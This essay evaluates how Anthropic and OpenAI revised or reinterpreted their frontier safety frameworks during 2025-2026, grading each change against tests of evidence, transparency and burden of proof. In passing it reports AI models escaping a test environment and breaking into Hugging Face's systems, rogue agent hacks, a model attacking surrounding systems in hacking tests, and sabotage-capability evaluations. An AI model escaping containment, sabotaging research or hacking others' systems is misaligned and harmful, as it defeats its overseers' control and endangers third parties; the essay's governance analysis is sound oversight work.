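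Anthropic could also have tightened its policy more without having to stop while rivals continued, which it wanted to avoid. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have guaranteed minimum staffing or funding for its Roadmap goals, or required the board to approve every model above a certain level of ability.

### Safer for whom?

Anthropic argued that the looser policy was safer for the world as a whole, but did not argue that it made Anthropic's own models safer. It wrote that if one company paused, the least careful developers would set the pace and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

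This argument can be right even if Anthropic's models are dangerous, as long as Anthropic reduces its rivals' risk by more than its own models add. Suppose rivals would create 20 units of risk if Anthropic stopped. If it continues, its own models add 4 units, but its research and example reduce its rivals' risk to 15. The total is then 19, so continuing is slightly safer. If its influence reduces their risk only to 18, the total is 22, and it should stop.

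Anthropic did offer evidence of its influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one, some companies introduced similar filters against biological weapons, and California, New York and the EU wrote frameworks into their rules. But Anthropic had all of this influence while its pause commitment was in force, so the evidence doesn't show that a company without one would have the same effect. Anthropic also offered no estimate of the risk it would add by continuing, and conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

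Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy Anthropic's removal of the pause commitment without copying the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. Six weeks later, Meta replaced "Stop development" with "Develop with Mitigations". This is the kind of change Williams and Freund feared, though nothing on record shows that Meta was following Anthropic.

Karnofsky thinks the new policy will reduce risk more effectively than the old one, but he calls it an open question whether the Roadmap will push staff as hard as the threat of a pause did. So Anthropic made a serious case for the loosening, after about a year of internal work, but gave little evidence for the step the case depends on. Its formal procedure required no more for loosening the commitment than it would have for tightening it.

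### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke a promise, although he accepts that it was right to announce the change openly and early. He argues that a company owes something for breaking a promise even if the promise was a mistake, and that critics who say this are not asking Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would. He would prefer Anthropic to say what it is "intending" to do, since people can't rely on a commitment that the company may drop when circumstances change.

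There is strong evidence that Anthropic encouraged people to rely on the promise. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once told a critic that the conditions for pausing were very clear and that anyone who missed them could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic of the company, says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Hubinger has since replied that he meant only that the lines were clear, not that Anthropic would never move them. Thomas, by contrast, wrote that much of the original text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look "much more ironclad" than they were. He said this showed poor judgment and deserved criticism, and he included himself among those who had acted poorly.

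Anthropic benefited from that impression. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that the company and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and make the case for voluntary rules when governments were considering stricter ones. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but saw the early commitments as an attempt to make regulation more likely.

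This criticism mainly concerns what Anthropic said between 2023 and 2025. If a company lets people think its promise is firmer than it is, it misleads them, and it becomes more honest when it corrects them. The revision could therefore be in good faith even if the earlier assurances were not. But people who relied on those assurances have good reason to trust Anthropic's next promise less.

The Midas Project notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this outcome in July 2024, when they wrote that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They expected investors and suppliers of computing power to push even a well-meaning company into acting like any other business. Their prediction came true, but that doesn't settle Anthropic's motive, because an honest company that concluded it could not pause alone would also have dropped the commitment.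 The Midas Project thinks the old policy failed because its requirements applied only to Anthropic, which is close to the company's own explanation.

Williams and Freund defend the removal by comparing it with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed it would then have lost its influence. It could also have kept the promise and used the exception for rivals, but that would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its models added. Williams and Freund prefer dropping the promise and explaining why, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause.

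### Calvin's list and Amodei's answer

The argument resumed in October 2026, after the leak of a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had given to some congressional offices. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange that followed. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed nine actions he found hard to reconcile with Anthropic's calls for caution. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, version 3.0, and the separate compliance framework Anthropic had written for California's law.

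Amodei replied that Anthropic had lost money or political support by backing California's law when regulation was unpopular, putting unusually strict biological filters on its models, and delaying the release of Mythos. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of Calvin's items better, including the draft bill. Version 3.0 was not one of the three, and he defended it and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility.

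Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices for safety, but it is little help in judging this revision, because a company can make real sacrifices and still drop the commitment that would require the largest one.

He also wrote that Anthropic had believed for many years in leading by example, and that this works far better if the company doing it is "at the frontier". If Anthropic has long thought it must stay at the frontier to do any good, its leaders probably do believe that pausing alone would be a mistake, which supports their sincerity. But that belief also suggests that a promise to pause alone conflicted with the company's strategy from the start, so Anthropic probably didn't discover the conflict between 2023 and 2026.

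### What later conduct has added

Some of what Anthropic has done since February supports its case. It arranged several outside reviews of its Risk Reports with METR, although Version 3.0 did not yet require them. It also met one of the harder goals on its Roadmap, which was to build an internal method for finding ways past its filters that matched all the participants in its public bounty programme. In February, it had only "moderate confidence" that it could do this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it finished on October 6, almost three months early, after testing an automated system against bounties for breaking its biological filters. Anthropic judged its own success, but the result fits Karnofsky's view that hard, reachable goals get work done without the threat of a pause.

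The most important test came in November, when Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. In version 3.0, that threshold used the same measure as the higher of Anthropic's two old research thresholds, though Anthropic later redefined the version 3.0 threshold. According to Karnofsky, crossing the old one would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown. The pause commitment might therefore well have applied within nine months of its removal. That makes the loosening far more than a technical change, and it suggests that Anthropic removed the commitment as it was getting close to having to act on it.

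But the disclosure also supports Karnofsky's claim about incentives. He had argued that a company would more readily admit its models were dangerous if the admission didn't force it to stop. Anthropic made such an admission, although it may also have done so because companies can face penalties for misleading investors in a securities filing.

Anthropic has also slowed down voluntarily. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that the company had paused some training after attacks by rogue AI agents. At the end of November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong about the company if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The six-week delay has a real cost, but it is much shorter than the pause of perhaps years that Karnofsky thought the old rules might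 require. When Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, the current text was still version 3.4, from July, so the company had not yet written its new restraint into the framework.

Other evidence is less favorable to Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. That pace is consistent with Anthropic's view that it should not slow down alone, but it shows how much the company now relies on persuading others to slow down with it.

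Anthropic's record on regulation therefore matters. Williams and Freund pointed out in the spring that if only collective action can make AI safe, Anthropic should push hard for strong laws, and that its efforts seemed to fall short of that. Anthropic's leaked draft bill gave critics another reason for doubt because it would have overridden a good deal of state law. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted, according to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In November, Amodei proposed stricter legislation and wrote that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model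 when something looks wrong. If Anthropic campaigns for such a requirement even when it would slow the company down, its explanation for version 3.0 will become much more credible.

### Good faith and merit

Anthropic probably dropped the commitment in good faith, but the change was not a recalibration, because its leaders did not find the old rule too strict for the danger. Karnofsky accepts that slowing down might be right if the rest of the industry did the same, so the disadvantage of pausing alone was central to the decision. The change is closer to the exception METR accepted in 2023, under which a developer may continue because of its rivals if it admits the danger remains. Anthropic was open about competition and admitted that it could not promise the safeguards it thought necessary. However, it acted before the emergency METR had in mind arose, and it had not clearly exhausted its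 other options, such as campaigning for regulation.

Several facts make a cynical explanation less likely. Anthropic discussed the change internally for about a year, announced it before a model had clearly forced a decision, and accepted headlines about a broken promise when a quieter rewording might have avoided them. But the company had a large commercial interest in the result, and it had let people overestimate the old commitment for more than two years.

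It is clearer that Anthropic made the change honestly than that the change was an improvement. If Anthropic would have broken its pause commitment, the new policy is probably better, because it produces more information and removes a reason to understate risk. Otherwise the new policy is probably worse, unless the company is right that its presence at the frontier makes its rivals safer. Nobody outside Anthropic can say with confidence whether it would have kept the commitment, and the company has not shown that its influence on rivals outweighs the risk it adds.

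The marks apply to the removal of the pause commitment and what replaced it.

| Test | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| New evidence | Partly met: it cited real experience of how the old rules worked, but no finding that the danger was lower, and it had foreseen some of the difficulties in 2023 |
| Published reasons | Met: it and Karnofsky explained the change at length, although the announcement did not mention pausing and some smaller removals went unexplained |
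| Independent review | Partly met: at least one outsider saw a draft and others examined the final text, but nobody published a review before it took effect |
| Equal willingness to tighten | Partly met: it added substantial duties to report, but removed most of the rules that could hold back a model |
| Higher burden of proof for loosening | Partly met: it made a serious case that the world would be safer, but gave little evidence for the crucial step and needed only the usual approval |

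## Do OpenAI's revisions pass the tests?

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment by rewriting its framework. OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, but it has made its most disputed decisions since then without changing the text. In February 2026 it reinterpreted a rule about safeguards, and in August it had to decide how much work to stop when a model approached the framework's highest danger level.

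### April 2025: version 2 of the Preparedness Framework

In December 2023, OpenAI published a trial version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. OpenAI planned to score each model from low to critical in four categories of danger, both with and without safeguards. The company could release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and could keep developing only those that scored high or below. Version 2 keeps only the top two levels. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

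OpenAI listed twelve key changes in an appendix. The table compares that list with the main differences between the two texts.

| Subject | 2023 beta | Version 2 | Direction | In OpenAI's list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on fine-tuned models | On versions trained for the particular misuse | Mentioned as a step to take if OpenAI will release the weights | Looser | No |
| Critical cyber ability | Can attack unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Can do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Tighter | No |
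| High biological ability | Includes helping an expert develop a novel threat | Covers only helping novices create known threats | Looser | No |
| Critical ability in AI research | Can do AI research on its own | Is a superhuman researcher, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Looser | Only in general terms |
| Models that can survive and copy themselves | Critical | A topic for research, with no threshold | Looser | Yes |
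| Unknown kinds of danger | A continual search for them | No explicit search | Looser | No |
| How OpenAI judges safeguards | Repeats the danger tests on the safeguarded model | Assesses each safeguard separately | Disputable | Yes |
| Reports on safeguards | A scorecard of risk levels | A dedicated report on how well the safeguards work | Tighter | Yes |

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and said it would handle it through usage rules and monitoring.

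Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to the change in fine-tuning tests. Fine-tuning is extra training on chosen examples, and it can bring out abilities that prompts alone miss. Fortune (2025) quotes Adler's complaint that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was happy overall to see the update. OpenAI's list of changes does omit this one. In the entry on testing methods, OpenAI promises a range of techniques but does not mention fine-tuning. However, OpenAI narrowed the duty and did not abolish it. In Version 2, it still suggests fine-tuning tests when outsiders will have the weights, and it says that letting customers fine-tune a model can require a new assessment.

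A sensible argument for the narrower duty is that someone who uses a model only through OpenAI's website can't retrain it, so a test of a retrained model may exaggerate what that person could do. But a thief who stole the weights could retrain the model, and the narrower test would miss what the thief could do with it. Version 2 hints at the argument for the narrower duty when it says that tests should depend on the expected level of access, but neither the list nor the announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), states it openly.

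Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* warns readers not to rely on OpenAI's list of changes because it is incomplete. But the omissions do not all favour OpenAI. The old definition of Critical cyber ability might never have applied, because almost no model could attack every software project in the world. The new definition is much easier to meet, which makes the rule stricter, and the list doesn't mention that either. If OpenAI had left out only the changes that loosened its rules, the list would look like concealment. Since it also leaves out an important tightening, carelessness is at least as good an explanation.

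The change in how OpenAI judges safeguards is harder to classify. The company calls its old approach "flawed" without saying why, but Alder's case suggests a reason. If Alder trained its model to refuse hacking requests and then repeated its break-in test, the model might refuse every task and score 0 out of 100. An attacker who got past the refusals could still use all the model's abilities. Checking how easily attackers defeat each safeguard is a better test. But OpenAI also replaced a required score with a judgment that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The Safety Advisory Group makes that judgment, but the company's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without it.

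OpenAI gave some evidence for the revision. Models that reason step by step had begun to improve without as much new training, so OpenAI was releasing better models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. This was new since 2023, but it does not explain why OpenAI should raise the bar for Critical ability in AI research. Mowshowitz objected that if OpenAI waited to confirm several months of progress at five times the old speed, its models would by then have advanced at least three generations. The framework reduces this problem by also treating a superhuman research agent as an earlier sign of Critical ability, but such an agent is still a much higher bar than the old one.

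The timing is also somewhat suspicious, because the old limits were about to start mattering. OpenAI wrote that its models could not yet do severe harm even without safeguards, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could.

| Test | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|
| New evidence | Partly met: it cited real changes in how models improve, but no finding behind the higher thresholds or the narrower fine-tuning tests |
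| Published reasons | Partly met: it listed twelve changes and explained several, but left out others in both directions |
| Independent review | Cannot be told: it mentioned external consultations, but not whether outsiders saw the proposed text |
| Equal willingness to tighten | Cannot be told: this was the first revision, and it went in both directions |
| Higher burden of proof for loosening | Not met: the same internal process handles every change, and OpenAI made no stronger case for the looser rules |

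### February 2026: a disputed reading of the cyber rule

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on February 5, 2026, is a safety report on a model for writing software. It treats the model as the company's first with High cyber ability, because OpenAI could not rule that level out. Version 2 requires several safeguards at that level, including safeguards against misalignment (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment".

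The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke California's law, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks, by releasing the model without these safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

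OpenAI did not claim to have the safeguards. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use. It argued instead that the requirement did not apply. In a note in the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability.

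The quoted phrase appears in version 2 in the description of the risk, not in the list of required safeguards. OpenAI explains there that a model with both abilities could escape the company's controls. This gives OpenAI's reading some support, since a safeguard against a danger that requires both abilities may be unnecessary if the model has only one.

The rest of the text supports the critics' reading. The requirement contains its own condition, large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could have listed autonomy as a second condition. Elsewhere, the framework already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with long-range autonomy reaches High in any category. If the cyber rule also depended on autonomy, it would add little. According to The Midas Project, Mowshowitz and Adler concluded that the wording was unambiguous. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule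 reasonably well, but a reader in 2025 would not have inferred it from the requirement itself.

### Did the model lack autonomy?

Even on OpenAI's reading, the safeguards were unnecessary only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company admitted that it had no robust tests for this. It relied on substitutes and on the judgment of its own experts.

The system card contains evidence on both sides. Irregular, a security lab, tested the model on challenges that require planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of them. But it succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks designed by OpenAI, which wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre saw it keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours.

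Apollo Research tested whether the model could sabotage AI research when told to. The model scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken arguments that a model is safe because it is incapable. OpenAI made this kind of argument for leaving out the safeguards.

OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It could not tell whether the model had High cyber ability, so it assumed the model did and added protections against misuse. It could not reliably measure the model's autonomy either, but it treated that lack of evidence as a reason not to add protections. A company that requires more proof to loosen a rule than to tighten it would have assumed the worse case both times.

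### How a rule can loosen while its text stays the same

Suppose Alder's newest model breaks into the test network in 22 of 100 attempts, over its threshold of 10. Alder then says that "breaks into" always meant breaking in undetected. The network's alarms caught 15 of the 22 break-ins, so the model's score is 7 and Alder can release it without filters.

This has the same effect as raising the threshold, but it doesn't change the text of Alder's framework. A redline would be blank, and there would be no new dated version or changelog entry. Zhu's method of tracing commitments through successive texts would also show no change. California's duty to justify a "material modification" would apply only if someone could show that an interpretation counts as one. Alder's own rules for approving revisions might not apply either.

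An explanation like Alder's can be honest, because people do write rules less clearly than they intend. The best evidence would be a document from before the disputed case in which staff already used the narrower meaning. Outsiders rarely see such documents, but they can check whether the company stated that meaning publicly before the disputed case, whether it corrects the text promptly, and whether it keeps to its reading when that reading works against it. For example, if Alder's next model broke in only 12 times but set off no alarms, Alder would have to count all 12 under its own reading.

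OpenAI disclosed its interpretation in the system card and admitted that the text could give readers the opposite impression, which is better than staying silent. But the first time the rule applied to a model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It could also have revised the framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that California's law requires very little, since a company can change its plan as needed so long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it. Anthropic revised its framework in April 2026 to clarify its AI research threshold, and it logged the change.

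In the system card, OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. Version 2 was still current more than six months later, on August 18, when OpenAI announced plans to change it.

| Test | OpenAI's reading of the cyber rule, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| New evidence | Not met: OpenAI relied on what it said it had meant in 2025, and not on anything it had learned about the risk |
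| Published reasons | Partly met: it disclosed the reading and the unclear wording, but did not explain why the requirement omits the condition |
| Independent review | Cannot be told: outsiders tested the model, but OpenAI did not say whether anyone outside reviewed its interpretation |
| Equal willingness to tighten | Cannot be told: one interpretation cannot show a pattern |
| Higher burden of proof for loosening | Not met: it left out safeguards on the strength of substitute tests, while admitting that it had no robust ones |

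### Summer 2026: Astra reaches Critical

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several critics said the models appeared to have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston agreed but acknowledged that the definition leaves room for dispute. It requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether these flaws were severe enough. OpenAI did not say at the time whether the models had reached Critical. In August, it said it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model of the two, as High.

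Johnston also returned to the February dispute, arguing that the misalignment safeguards should have applied even on OpenAI's reading, because the models had reportedly worked on their own for days. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had underestimated the abilities of the model that escaped and so had not been monitoring it. This shows that a safeguard can fail if it applies only once the developer has recognised an ability, because the developer may not recognise it. It does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous in February.

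OpenAI then faced the question of whether a more capable model, Astra, had reached Critical. Astra had not been involved in the July incident.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's view of Astra | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | It "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability | Paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls |
| August 18 | Astra may be Critical | Kept its largest planned training run on hold, continued smaller runs, and announced changes to the framework |
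| August 28 | No new public assessment | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| September 1 | Astra is Critical | Judged the safeguards sufficient for release, with limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities |

OpenAI had also paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the July incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says this could be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

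The restrictions raised OpenAI's costs and could interrupt its work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If the system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI applied these measures before it was sure that Astra was Critical.

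### Did version 2 require a full halt?

Version 2's rule for Critical cyber ability requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI kept developing Astra during August, under stricter controls. Whether OpenAI broke the rule depends on when the rule took effect and what was enough to lift it.

OpenAI might say that the rule took effect only when it designated Astra as Critical on September 1, by which time its safeguards were ready. But that reading would let the company postpone a halt by postponing the designation. It is also hard to reconcile with another passage in version 2, which calls for extra safeguards during the development of models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical. And in February, OpenAI had treated a finding that it "cannot rule out" High capability as enough to apply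 the rules for that level.

A better defence relies on the word "specified". Read literally, the rule requires OpenAI to halt only until it has decided what the safeguards must be, not until it has built them. OpenAI listed stricter controls on August 7, the day after it concluded that Astra might be Critical, so the halt could have ended almost immediately. Other parts of version 2 still require safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, and OpenAI could say it met this requirement by pausing work that fell short of the new controls.

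The literal reading makes the promise much weaker than "halt further development" sounds. It also leaves outsiders with little to check, because version 2 gives examples of safeguards and security practices for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and the two later announcements describe many protections, but none of them mentions the halt rule or explains how OpenAI satisfied it, though the company could have told readers in one paragraph which interpretation it was using.

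The missing standard also matters for the decision to release Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements, and refusals are only one layer of protection. But readers can't tell whether 91.5% is high enough, because OpenAI, unlike Alder with its filters, had not published a required figure in advance.

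Version 2 also says that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. That was not a promise, but events happened in the opposite order. OpenAI announced the update after finding that Astra might be Critical, and two weeks later it confirmed the finding using version 2's definition.

Much of OpenAI's conduct counts in its favour. It announced the possible danger within a day of reaching its conclusion, when it could have kept testing in private. It based the final designation on demanding work by experts, in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer. The wording OpenAI adopted in 2025 made the designation easier, because attacks on a browser and an operating system would hardly have shown that Astra could break into "all software projects", as the earlier wording required.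 That change was a tightening, and it helped to slow one of OpenAI's most important models, though OpenAI had left it out of its own list of changes.

### The rewrite and the second framework

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the planned update as a rewrite. OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to connect monitoring, alignment and security across training and release, and that it intended to involve outside organisations. It did not say what would happen to the halt rule. New abilities and a serious incident are good evidence that the old framework was incomplete, and they support stricter rules, but they would not on their own justify removing the halt rule.

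The rewrite concerns only one of OpenAI's two frameworks. On May 28, 2026, the company published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* borrows the definition of Critical cyber ability almost word for word for its highest tier, but it does not include the duty to halt. It says instead that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable and may approve continued development of one whose remaining risk is acceptable.

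As with Anthropic's two documents, OpenAI might be able to drop the halt rule from the better-known one without giving the state a reason. OpenAI names the legal document as its framework under California's law, and that is the only one of the two in which it promises a changelog and a justification for material updates. A regulator might object that, according to the legal document, the two frameworks together set out the company's practices. The disputed cyber rule is in the same position, because the legal document includes neither the requirement for misalignment safeguards nor OpenAI's condition about autonomy.

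Readers can learn most about the rewrite from how OpenAI handles those two rules. If OpenAI defines a Critical standard in advance and keeps the duty to stop until it meets that standard, it will turn an unclear promise into one that outsiders can check. If it adds the autonomy condition to the cyber rule, it should list that as a loosening and explain how it will measure autonomy.

The marks cover OpenAI's decisions about Astra and the announced rewrite, from August 7 to September 1. The embedded assessments came later and do not affect the marks.

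| Test | OpenAI, August to September 2026 |
|---|---|
| New evidence | Partly met: Astra's results and the July incident showed greater danger, but OpenAI cited no finding that a partial pause was enough |
| Published reasons | Partly met: it described its pauses and safeguards in detail, but never explained how they satisfied the halt rule |
| Independent review | Cannot be told: it promised outside testing of Astra's abilities, but did not say whether anyone outside reviewed the decision to continue or the planned changes to the framework |
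| Equal willingness to tighten | Partly met: it accepted costly restrictions quickly, but had not yet written them into the framework |
| Higher burden of proof for loosening | Partly met: it restricted work on preliminary evidence and restarted the large run only after new requirements were in place, but it judged its own evidence and no written rule required the difference |
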